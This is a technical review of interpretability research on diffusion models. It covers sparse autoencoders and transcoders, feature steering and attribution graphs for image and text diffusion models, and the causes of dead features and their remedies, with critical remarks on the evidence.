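Shabalin and colleagues steered image generation by adding a feature's direction to a rectangular area of the picture at layer 18. In their examples, they steered only the first five of seven denoising steps, because steering all seven produced visible artefacts. The artefacts may appear because the dictionary was learned from activations on pure noise, so its directions fit later activations less well.

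Steering with a feature often had the effect that its top images suggested, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. For example, an anime-style feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that each kind of image has its own local set of features, and that steering works only within it. The edits may also have been too weak, since Surkov and colleagues got their best results on FLUX.1 by adding a feature at every layer from 18 onwards.

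### D-Scope: finding one feature for an edit

*D-Scope* (September 2026) measures steering on a much larger scale, with 150 autoencoders, but on smaller transformers than FLUX.1. The autoencoders are for two one-step models, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, each with 0.6 billion parameters. They cover five layers, three sparsity rules and five ways of preparing the activations, and each has 18,432 features.

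The method finds a feature that matches a written request such as "red dress". For each feature, it cuts out the most active patch from each of the 64 images that activate the feature most. SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, turns the patches into vectors, and their weighted average represents the feature. Direct retrieval picks the feature whose average is closest to the vector for "red dress". It often finds a feature for dresses rather than for redness, so contrastive retrieval uses the difference between the vectors for "red dress" and "dress". The edit then adds the feature's direction f to every activation h in the target area:

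h′ = h + ρ · R(t) · f

Here R(t) is the typical length of an activation at that denoising step, and ρ sets the strength. The direction and ρ stay the same throughout generation, so only the size of the edit changes over time. To test transfer, the dictionaries for SANA-Sprint were also used on SANA, the multi-step model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled.

The benchmark tests 100 changes of colour, material, texture, appearance or state in ten contexts each, for a total of 1,000 cases. In half of the contexts the prompt does not specify the property, and in the other half it asks for something different, such as a green dress. The gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the target area and the request. LPIPS measures unwanted change outside that area.

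Two reference methods use no dictionary. One generates a new picture from a prompt that describes the edited scene. The other runs the model on both prompts, averages the difference between their activations in the target area, and adds the result the same way a feature is added. The table compares these methods with single features from one type of dictionary, trained with an L1 penalty and an offset b initialised at the mean activation.

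| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: change elsewhere | Nitro: gain | Nitro: change elsewhere | SANA: gain | SANA: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 0.038 | 0.393 | 0.036 | 0.290 | 0.039 | 0.421 |
| Activation difference | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.219 |
| One feature, contrastive | 0.033 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.030 | 0.242 |
| One feature, direct | 0.026 | 0.164 | 0.022 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.224 |

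With the best dictionaries, a single feature chosen from text alone achieves 86 per cent of the gain from the activation difference on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78 per cent on Nitro. The activation difference is also the simpler method, and it disturbs the rest of the picture less on the two SANA models. The dictionary's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a second generation to work out the edit.

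The absolute gains are probably inflated for all the steering methods. For every case, the evaluation tries ten strengths and keeps the one with the largest gain, so even a useless direction would often appear to help a little. The benchmark doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how large this effect is. SigLIP 2 also chooses the feature, selects the strength and scores the result, so an edit could score well because of that model's quirks.

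On the multi-step SANA model, features learned from one step still produced clear gains, as Surkov and colleagues had found for SDXL. The change elsewhere was larger than on SANA-Sprint, but it was also larger for the activation difference, so transferring the dictionary is probably not the main reason.

*D-Scope* uses a better control in a separate style-removal test. It applies SAeUron's editing rule to one feature per style, using the two one-step models and classifiers trained for each. Editing the feature chosen for a style removed that style in 53.8 per cent of cases on SANA-Sprint and 44.0 per cent on Nitro. Editing a feature chosen for another style removed it in only 3.5 and 1.2 per cent, respectively. The effect therefore depends on which feature is edited, although about half of the pictures kept their style.

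An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while using few of its features. In an early layer of Nitro, one of the 150 autoencoders explained 99.97 per cent of the variance but used only 1.5 per cent of its features. In every comparison, starting the offset b at the mean or median activation instead of zero increased the share of features in use.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE identifies the features present at one point in the network but doesn't show how they arose. Suppose one layer has a feature for the word "cat" and a later layer has a feature for cat eyes in the picture. Several MLPs lie between them, and each applies a nonlinear function to every neuron, so the first feature's influence on the second depends on everything else that is active.

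Mazur and colleagues addressed this with transcoders, which other researchers had developed for language models. Where an SAE reconstructs its own input, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x_mod + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here x_mod is x after a scale and shift that depend on the timestep, as in TIDE. The transcoder approximates the MLP, so it can replace the MLP and express its computation in terms of named features. The encoder shows what activates each feature, and the decoder shows what the feature adds to the running sum.

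Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, one for each stream in the first 16 blocks. Each has 49,152 features and uses an L1 penalty. To check whether predicting an MLP's output is harder than reconstructing it, they also trained matching SAEs on the MLP outputs of three blocks. At the same number of active features, the transcoders' errors were similar to the SAEs' or slightly lower.

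An MLP in FLUX.1 doesn't receive the timestep directly, but the scales and shifts applied to its input depend on it. Giving the timestep to the transcoders helps mainly with text tokens. When Mazur and colleagues retrained the transcoders for two blocks without it, the error on text tokens in block 6 roughly doubled, from 0.0088 to 0.0174 of the variance. In block 12, the text transcoder needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. This is probably because the prompt stays the same during generation, so much of the change in the text tokens comes from the timestep. Image tokens also change because the picture does, and a correction for the timestep can't account for that.

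The transcoders approximate the MLPs well but not exactly. When Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs at once and generated pictures from 512 prompts, the final image latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in fine detail.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces which earlier features made a chosen feature active. It applies to one prompt, one denoising step and one feature at one position. Mazur and colleagues build it as follows:

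1. They run the original model once and store its activations, its attention weights and the error of every transcoder.
2. They replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the stored error, and fix the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers at their stored values. For this input the model's output stays the same. As long as the same features remain active, all influences between features are now linear.
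3. They calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to the target, using one backward pass through the network.
4. They repeat the third step for the most influential of these features, up to 1,000 times.
5. They merge features that appear at several positions and discard the least influential ones.

The contribution of a source feature to the target is

A = z · (g ⊙ m)ᵀ f

where z is the source's strength and f the direction it adds. The vector g gives the target's sensitivity to changes in the running sum at that point, m holds the factors by which the block scales its MLP output, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Apart from a constant, the contributions of all features, stored errors and inputs add up exactly to the target's value before ReLU.

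Suppose a cat feature in the text has strength 4 and the rest of the formula comes to 0.5, so the feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the target. If a dog feature contributes −0.6, the errors contribute 0.4 and the inputs contribute 0.2, the total is 2.0. Negative contributions are useful because they show which features suppress another feature.

A graph takes about 40 minutes to compute on one H100 GPU. For image features, merging and pruning shrink it from about 10,000 nodes to about 300.

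### How much a graph accounts for

The stored errors keep the sums correct, but they are the part of the computation that the transcoders did not capture. Mazur and colleagues measured the errors' share in 86 graphs from their case studies.

| Source of the target's value | Image features | Text features |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Error terms | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Inputs | 11.9% | 5.9% |
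| Dropped as too small or pruned | 11.9% | 6.5% |

The error terms also include features that the search found but did not trace because it had reached its limit. The graph for a text feature is therefore nearly complete, while in the graph for an image feature, other features account for roughly half of that feature's value.

Mazur and colleagues tested whether the graphs describe the original model by removing single features from it and measuring how the others changed. The predicted and actual effects had an average rank correlation of 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. The graphs are a reasonable guide to which features matter more, but they can be far off for a particular pair of features.

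The graphs leave out some of the computation. Because they treat attention weights as fixed, they show where information flowed but not why the model attended there. They also stop at block 16 of 57 and don't extend to the final image. Mazur and colleagues chose their case studies from about 150 graphs, after looking through some 2,000 features, so the examples aren't a random sample.

### From text-driven to image-driven computation

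To see how the sources of a feature change over time, Mazur and colleagues took 20 image features, each with its own prompt, and built a graph for each of schnell's four denoising steps. Across the 80 graphs, they measured the share of total attribution that came from text-token sources. The average share fell from 89.9 per cent at the first step to 5.4 per cent at the last, and the share fell over the run for all 20 features.

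The analysis was repeated on FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at steps with the same noise levels. A noise level of 1 is pure noise, and 0 is a clean image latent.

| Noise level | FLUX.1 schnell, text share | FLUX.1 dev, text share | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| about 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| about 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
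| about 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

On both FLUX.1 models, most of the change happens before the noise level reaches 0.75. Schnell reaches that level in one step, while dev takes 19 of its 50 steps. A finer analysis of dev could show when in those 19 steps the image tokens take over. Dev's lower starting value comes mainly from six features that were barely active in pure noise.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium changes in the same direction but only about half as much, and individual features vary widely. At the lowest noise level in the table, 17 per cent of its attribution still comes straight from the prompt's input vectors, compared with about 1 per cent in the FLUX.1 models. The comparison is imperfect because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses classifier-free guidance and the graphs cover only the prompted run. Its image transcoders also have between 867 and 2,986 active features per token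 with the same sparsity penalty, and its graphs predict the effects of removing features less well.

Part of the shift is inevitable because the image tokens contain only noise at the start. The prompt can still matter later, when the text share is low. Once the text has helped form a cat, the cat is in the image latent, and the measure attributes its influence at later steps to the image. The measure includes each stream's error terms, so the result doesn't depend on whether the features are interpretable.

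An intervention by Mazur and colleagues supports the same account. They found a group of text features for "cat" and multiplied their strengths by −30, using 12 prompts with three starting noises each. People who didn't know which edit they were looking at judged the pictures. The edit removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of the pictures when applied in the first two steps, and from none when applied in the last two. In a single watercolour example, early suppression removed the style and late suppression left the picture unchanged.

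The watercolour result agrees with the prompt-switching results of Sammani and colleagues. It is also compatible with the mid-run style edits of Tinaz and colleagues, who changed the image representation rather than the text. The test splits only four steps into two pairs, so it is too coarse to separate an early stage from a middle one anyway.

### Correcting a colour the model prefers

FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph for an image feature that responds to red areas, Mazur and colleagues found that text features on the words "stop sign" increased the red feature's activation more strongly than features for "white" decreased it.

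One experiment tested whether the graph helps to choose which features to suppress. Each edit could change the red feature and three others in the text tokens, multiplying all four by −80. The methods differed only in how they chose the other three. The test used eight prompts with 30 starting noises each, and one person labelled the pictures without knowing which method had been used.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
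|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With the three most distinctive compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| With the three most often active alongside it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| With three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead over the next best method, 82.1 against 76.7 per cent, isn't statistically significant. That method needs only a record of which features are active together, which an ordinary SAE could supply. The graph's clearer advantage is that it destroys fewer objects. It did so in roughly 33 pictures, 30 of which came from a single prompt, for a blue strawberry. However, the difference in destroyed objects was much smaller when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures. Mazur and colleagues had also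 already seen the graph's features work on three of the eight prompts.

The evidence is stronger for the other two models. Among pictures that were red before the edit, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9 per cent on FLUX.1 dev, compared with 62.7 per cent for features that are active together. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 65.7 and 41.4 per cent. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects, 7.2 against 31.3 per cent on dev and 33.3 against 57.6 per cent on Stable Diffusion. All these figures rely on labels from the vision-language model.

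Graphs can also reveal features that a search by activation would miss. In the graph for a cat feature in the image, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and lowers the cat feature's activation. Suppressing dog features alone turned a dog into a cat in 2.8 per cent of pictures, and reversing the newly found feature alone never did. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1 per cent of pictures, even with weaker edits.

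Finding the right text features doesn't always give control over the picture. For "a room without a cat", FLUX.1 schnell usually draws a cat, although text features for emptiness are active on the word "without". Strengthening these features raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75 to 12.5 per cent, while suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat every time. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the text's influence may fade too soon to overcome the model's tendency to draw a cat. But they strengthened the emptiness features at every step, including the first, when most of the influence comes from the text. The weak effect therefore seems more likely to come from a missing connection between those features and the image than from a lack of time.

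## Diffusion models that generate text

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A masked diffusion language model starts with a placeholder, the mask token, at every position of its answer and replaces these with tokens of text over a series of denoising steps. The masking rate, which is the share of positions still hidden, corresponds to the noise level in image diffusion. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) describes how one such model, LLaDA, is trained. For each example, training draws a random masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t, and the network learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The loss is the average of −log p over the hidden positions, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct token. During generation, the network predicts all hidden tokens at each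 step, but the sampler keeps only some of the predictions. The sampler in *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, keeps those above a confidence threshold and leaves the rest for later steps.

### DLM-Scope: hidden and visible words

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models for comparison, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Dream and Qwen are the closer pair because Dream was developed from Qwen2.5. Each autoencoder uses TopK and has about 16,000 features. The autoencoders take the running sum as input at six layers per model, from layer 1 to layer 27 in Dream and from layer 1 to layer 30 in LLaDA.

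For each diffusion model, Wang and colleagues trained one set of dictionaries on hidden positions and another on visible ones, to isolate the effect of masking on the features. The network starts from a known word at a visible position, but at a hidden one it always starts from the same placeholder and must predict the word. *Elastic-dLLM* (2026) supports treating the two kinds of position separately, since their activations formed two distinct clusters in a two-dimensional plot.

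To test the dictionaries, Wang and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with their reconstructions and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss typically rose in the ordinary models, but it fell in early layers of Dream and LLaDA when only a few features were active. A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so the drop doesn't show that those dictionaries are accurate. In LLaDA, the change generally shrank towards zero with more active features. The sparse reconstructions may help by removing detail that later layers don't need, but the experiment doesn't test this.

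Their measure of explained variance also gives higher scores than the usual one. It compares the error with the total squared length of the activations instead of their variation around the mean, so reproducing a constant offset raises an autoencoder's score.

### How features change as the text fills in

The order in which the sampler fixes words has a large effect on Dream's accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested three orders on 800 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 128 steps and one new token per step. Dream answered 8 per cent correctly when the order was random, 56 per cent when the sampler started with the positions where the best candidate was furthest ahead of the second best, and 59 per cent when it started with those where the predicted probabilities were least spread out.

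They then compared the strongest features at each position between neighbouring steps. In the random order, the features changed little. In the two confidence-based orders, the features of hidden words changed more at first and then settled quickly. After the sampler had fixed a word, its features in deep layers kept changing, which is possible because every position still receives information from the words appearing around it. The single strongest feature mostly stayed the same in all three orders.

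Wang and colleagues conjecture that these patterns indicate how well an order works. The evidence is thin, because two of the three orders are similar and the test covers one model and one task. The averages also cover different kinds of words, because the words still hidden late in a confidence-based run are those the model predicts with the least confidence, while in a random order they are a typical sample. *Schedule-Calibrated Commitment Order in Blockwise Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the sampler's schedule and selection rule as part of the system being measured.

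### Steering compared with ordinary language models

To steer the models, Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps, at all positions in Dream and only at hidden ones in LLaDA. Their score is the gain in how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept, plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it is usually low for fluent text. The table shows the scores with 80 active features.

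| Layer | Qwen | Dream, hidden-word dictionary | Dream, visible-word dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

With either dictionary, Dream scores higher than Qwen at every layer except 14. Wang and colleagues describe the diffusion models' scores in deep layers as typically 2 to 10 times higher. For this pair, the ratio is at most 1.6 at layer 23 and is meaningless at layer 27, where Qwen's score is negative. The amount of steering also differs, because Dream receives the addition at every position in all 30 steps, while Qwen receives it in a single left-to-right pass.

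The hidden-word dictionaries trained on the base Dream model also work on its instruction-tuned version, except at layer 27, where the base model's dictionary raises the loss much more than one trained on the tuned model.

### When word identities settle

Wang and colleagues steered with equal strength at every step. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tested whether it helps to concentrate steering on the steps in which an attribute such as topic or sentiment forms. They studied Dream, LLaDA and two much smaller models, MDLM and SEDD, which share an architecture and training data but have different losses.

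They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active features on texts with masking rates spread evenly over the whole range. Unlike in *DLM-Scope*, one dictionary per layer covers both masked and visible words. A feature can still depend on the masking rate. In MDLM, one feature barely distinguished positive from negative reviews when the text was nearly complete, but distinguished them much better when almost all of the text was masked.

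To see when word identities settle, Zhou and colleagues adapted the logit lens, a method from research on ordinary language models. A language model's last stage multiplies the final activation by a matrix W that gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation h from an earlier layer and takes the highest-scoring word:

ŷ = argmax(W · h)

Zhou and colleagues did this at every layer and denoising step and counted how often the result matched the word in the finished text. The table shows the matches for MDLM in a run of 128 steps.

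| Block | First step | Halfway | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 11 (last) | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

MDLM's predictions form gradually over layers and steps. In the larger models, predictions become readable abruptly at a late layer, 22 in Dream and 26 in LLaDA. Part of the rise in matches over time is inevitable, because more words are already visible in the input at later steps. At positions still hidden, the matches in MDLM's last block rose from 3.6 to 53.1 per cent, which is better evidence that the model's prediction often settles before the sampler fixes the word.

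The logit lens can miss a word that is encoded in a form it can't decode. For MDLM, it found at most about 8 per cent of the words until Zhou and colleagues also applied the model's own adjustment for the noise level. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the lens was difficult to get working well on the intermediate layers of another diffusion language model.

### When topic, sentiment and style form

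Zhou and colleagues identified features for each attribute by comparing two sets of texts: sports and business news for topic, positive and negative film reviews for sentiment, and formal and informal writing for style. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

d = (m_1 − m_2) / √((v_1 + v_2) / 2)

Here m_1 and m_2 are the feature's average strengths in the two sets, and v_1 and v_2 are their variances. They then generated 5,000 texts per model and kept those in which a classifier confidently recognised the attribute. For these texts, they tracked the top 20 features over the run, divided the run into eight equal blocks and calculated each block's share of the total rise in strength.

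In MDLM's deepest studied layer, topic features completed half of their rise by step 22 of 1,024 (2 per cent of the run), and sentiment features by step 232 (23 per cent). In the first block, topic features completed 71 per cent of their rise in MDLM and 75 per cent in SEDD. The order was different in LLaDA, where sentiment features completed about 72 per cent of their rise in the first block, but topic and style features completed only 27 to 35 per cent. In Dream, features for all three attributes rose only in the last two blocks.

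Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream's rise comes late because the model started as an ordinary language model. The sampler may be a simpler explanation, because Dream generated 64 tokens in 256 steps. With 64 hidden tokens and r steps left, an even pace requires 64/r tokens per step, which is less than one until r = 64. A sampler that rounds this number down would fill in no tokens during the first 192 steps. The network would then receive the same input each time, and its features could not change. Zhou and colleagues measured no rise in the six blocks that make up those 192 steps.

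They also checked whether the features respond to words already visible or anticipate words to come. They divided the features' average strength at hidden positions by the sum of the averages at hidden and visible positions, so a value above 0.5 means the features are stronger where no word has appeared yet. For topic features in MDLM, the value was about 0.55 to 0.80 early in the run. For sentiment features at layer 5, it began near 0.10, so those features mostly responded to visible words.

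### Does timed steering work better?

Zhou and colleagues steer by changing the strength z_j of each selected feature to

z_j′ = z_j + α · w(t) · δ_j

where δ_j is the difference between the feature's average strengths in the two sets of texts, and α sets the overall strength. For timed steering, w(t) is the current block's share of the rise divided by the largest block's share. Steering at every step uses w(t) = 1 throughout.

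For each method, they tried values of α from 1 to 20 and kept the one that gave the highest classifier confidence in the target attribute while keeping the text quality acceptable. The table averages the results for topic, sentiment and style. A language model scored fluency from 1 to 5.

| Model | Confidence, unsteered | Confidence, every step | Confidence, timed | Fluency, unsteered | Fluency, every step | Fluency, timed |
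|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2% | 89.5% | 89.1% | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33.4% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35.1% | 95.0% | 84.8% | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| Dream | 30.8% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

The result is clearest for MDLM, where timed steering achieves almost the same control and lowers perplexity from 86.3 to 59.7. In SEDD and LLaDA, the text also improves, but control falls by 9 to 10 percentage points. In LLaDA, the drop may be partly because the best α for sentiment and style was 20, the highest value tested.

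Timed steering produced significantly better text than the next best SAE method in 22 of 28 test conditions, which included combinations of attributes. Four of the six exceptions were in Dream. If Dream's sampler fixes no words in the first three quarters of the run, edits made then do not affect the final text, so timed and constant steering would differ much less.

Zhou and colleagues found that timed steering gave better text in 82.2 per cent of comparisons at equal confidence, but higher confidence in only 46.7 per cent of comparisons at equal text quality. A method with a better trade-off throughout should do better in both, so the benefit is less general than one would conclude from the first figure alone.

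At equal α, timed steering was at least as good as untimed steering in 97.5 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence about the effect of timing, because w(t) never exceeds 1 and so timed steering adds less in total. If one of eight blocks has 71 per cent of the rise, the weights average only 0.18.

The same problem affects Zhou and colleagues' test of a theoretical prediction. A simple model of steering's benefits and harms predicts that timing should help most when an attribute forms in a few steps, and the ranking of the three attributes matched this prediction in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA. But the test measured the benefit at equal α, where a more concentrated schedule also steers less overall, and weaker steering usually damages the text less. Applying the same weights to the wrong blocks would show how much the timing itself contributes.

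Steering doesn't always need an SAE dictionary. In Dream, adding the difference between the average activations of the two sets of texts gave 95.5 per cent confidence and a fluency of 2.96, compared with 2.21 for timed steering with SAE features. In LLaDA, the same method reached only 52.8 per cent confidence.

Fluency is difficult to measure. Strong steering made LLaDA produce repetitive text with misleadingly low perplexity, so Zhou and colleagues relied on the fluency scores for that model. The *DLM-Scope* scores for LLaDA include perplexity, so they may also be misleading.

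### Comparison with image models

Topic forms very early in MDLM and SEDD, much as layout does in Stable Diffusion v1.4. In both text and image models, some features carry information about content before it appears in the output, and the order in which properties form varies between models. The timings can't be compared, because these text samplers fix words one by one, while an image sampler refines the whole image latent at every step. At step 22 of 1,024, MDLM has fixed roughly 22 of its 1,024 tokens and the rest are hidden, whereas an image model 2 per cent of the way through has a slightly less noisy version of the entire picture. A feature's average strength in text therefore depends partly on how many words are visible and which ones the sampler chose first. The changes that Wang and colleagues measured after a word was fixed have no direct counterpart in images, because no part of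 an image latent is final until the last step.

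## What makes these autoencoders hard to train

The SDXL Turbo dictionaries had no dead features, while more than 99 per cent of the features in the first FLUX.1 dictionaries were dead. This is probably partly because some layers produce activation vectors with a large constant part, which can disable most of a dictionary before training begins.

### How features die before training starts

Suppose the first entry of every activation is close to 1,000, whatever the picture shows, and the other 1,279 entries vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The encoder starts with random rows of length one and offsets of zero. If a feature's weight on the first entry is −0.01, that entry adds −10 to the feature's input. The other entries together add a value that varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, so the total stays near −10 and ReLU turns it into zero for practically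 every activation. A weight of +0.01 would keep the input positive all the time. Both weights are small compared with the entries of a random row of this length, which are typically about 0.028 in size.

A feature that is always zero receives no gradient, so training doesn't adjust its weights. TopK can also make a feature always zero even when its input is positive, because the features with the largest weights on the first entry are in the top k for every activation.

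Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the size of the constant part as

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the average activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. In the example, γ is about 28. For a test on 100,000 activations, they derive the share of features whose input is always negative as Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 44 per cent. For TopK with k = 64 and 8,192 features, the share that never reaches the top 64 is roughly Φ(2.42 − 4.26/γ), or about 99 per cent.

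They compared γ with the number of dead features at the start of training in 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genome models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, was 0.89 for features that TopK never selects and 0.82 for features that are always negative.

The set includes one image diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 37 layers. AlphaFold3, a protein model, also contains a diffusion module, but its activations came from another part of the network. In layer 4 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, TopK selected none of 61.4 per cent of the features at the start of training. Subtracting the average activation left no such features in any layer of the model. The activations came from small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, and Simon and colleagues don't compare denoising steps.

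### Centring the activations

The decoder offset b could bring dead features back by learning the average activation during training, but it learns slowly. The gradient of a weight grows with the size of the input, while the gradient of an offset doesn't, so the active features learn to reproduce the average first and leave little error for b to learn from. In layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, b had captured less than 0.3 per cent of the average after 100,000 training steps.

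The remedy is to set b to the centre of the activations before training. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, because a few extreme vectors can distort the mean. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, starting b at the mean raised the share of dead features from 57.6 to 91.7 per cent, while starting it at the geometric median reduced the share to zero. Centring can also improve the features that survive. On the protein model ESM3, a centred dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred dictionary of 8,192 captured 73.

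Centring is not always enough, because when a few directions contain almost all the variation, TopK still mostly selects features that point along them. In one layer of the genome model Evo1, centring reduced the share of features that were dead at the start of training only from 95.9 to 73.0 per cent, while whitening reduced it to zero. Whitening also helped with FLUX.1. Features can also die later in training if the sparsity penalty is too strong. In layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty had no dead features at the start after centring, but with the strongest penalty about 80 per cent were dead by the end.

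Large image transformers have entries like the one in the example. According to *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025), entry 676 dominates at every image position in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and entries 154 and 1446 do so in FLUX. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* that the size of such entries depends mainly on the timestep and hardly at all on the prompt. Disrupting them left objects and layout mostly intact but removed fine detail, so an autoencoder can't ignore them.

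Subtracting a single centre cannot fully remove the large entry, because its size depends on the timestep. Suppose the entry is 1,000 in early steps and 600 in late ones. Subtracting the overall average of 800 leaves 200 early and −200 late. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on this entry then receives −2 early and +2 late, so it tends to switch on halfway through generation whatever the picture shows.

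### Reviving dead features

Most earlier remedies try to revive features after they have died. The usual auxiliary loss trains inactive features to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave. Yeung and colleagues give this loss a weight of 1/32, as do Lei and Yao. But the loss applies ReLU first, so a feature whose input to ReLU is always negative still receives no gradient. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of features were dead after ordinary training, about 25 per cent with the auxiliary loss and almost none with centring.

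The auxiliary loss also requires a rule for when a feature counts as dead. Yeung and colleagues count a feature as dead after 2,000 training examples without activity, while Simon and colleagues wait for 256,000. A working feature that is active in one in 10,000 examples has about an 82 per cent chance of being inactive for 2,000 in a row, so the shorter limit treats many rare but working features as dead.

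Resampling gives dead features new weights, usually pointing towards activations that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. TIDE (Huang et al.) periodically revives inactive features and starts each encoder row as a copy of the feature's decoder direction. Resampling can rescue a feature that is always negative, but the new weights may have the same problem if the large average remains.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change the encoder instead. In an ordinary autoencoder, the encoder row w that detects a feature and the direction f that the decoder adds can drift apart. Aligned training keeps their product w · f at exactly 1 by computing the row from a freely trained vector a:

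w = a + ((1 − a · f) / ‖f‖²) · f

If f = (1, 0) and a = (−0.4, 0.3), then a · f = −0.4, so the formula adds 1.4f to a and gives w = (1, 0.3). The feature now responds to the direction it adds. On two language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this method reduced dead features from about 20 per cent in ordinary L1 autoencoders with 4,096 features to nearly zero, without an auxiliary loss or resampling.

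The method may not replace centring for diffusion transformers, because the constraint doesn't remove a constant offset. Even if w and f are the same unit vector, so that their dot product is 1, a weight of −0.01 on an entry of 1,000 still contributes −10. Brzozowski and Chung did not test a diffusion model.

### Activations that change in size

Even with every feature alive, an autoencoder may mostly learn to reconstruct the steps or blocks with the largest activations. Suppose activations have length 10 at one step and length 1 at another, and the reconstruction error is a tenth of the length at both. The squared errors are 1 and 0.01, so the first step accounts for 99 per cent of the loss. Improving the reconstruction at the second step barely lowers the loss, even if the picture's details form at that step.

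The three common remedies differ in what they correct:

| Remedy | Balances steps in the loss | Removes each step's average from the encoder's input |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising every entry at every step | Yes | Yes |
| Dividing by one constant per block | No, only blocks | No |
| Conditioning the encoder on the timestep | No | It can learn to |

Yeung and colleagues normalise every entry at each recorded step. They normalise again after subtracting the linear predictions, because the first activation and the remainders differ in scale. This is the most thorough correction, and it removes the changing offset in the example above. But it treats all entries and steps as equally important, including those that contain mostly noise.

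For SharedSAE, Lei and Yao calculate the constant for block b as

σ_b = μ_b / √d

where μ_b is the average length of the block's updates and d is the number of entries. With d = 1,280 and an average length of 72, σ_b is about 2. Dividing by it brings the four blocks to the same average size. The constant is the same at all 50 steps, so steps with larger updates still contribute more to the loss.

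Conditioning lets the encoder adjust to the noise level, but it doesn't by itself change how the loss weights errors. He et al. use a simpler form of conditioning than TIDE's scale and shift, adding a learned vector e(t) to the activation before encoding, and they train with an ordinary squared error. This vector could cancel the average activation at each timestep, but it is an additive parameter like b, so training may be just as slow to fit a large average.

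Scale also matters when researchers train a separate network for each block. The MLP outputs in FLUX.1 differ in scale between blocks by about a factor of ten. To make errors comparable across blocks, Mazur and colleagues divide each transcoder's squared error by the variance of the outputs it predicts.

### Near-copies in the training data

A run of 50 steps with an 8 × 8 grid yields 3,200 activations per picture, but they are far from independent. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yeung and colleagues found that predicting no change since the previous recorded step, ten steps earlier, explained 57.4 per cent of the variance in the normalised activations, and their fitted linear predictions explained 66.5 per cent.

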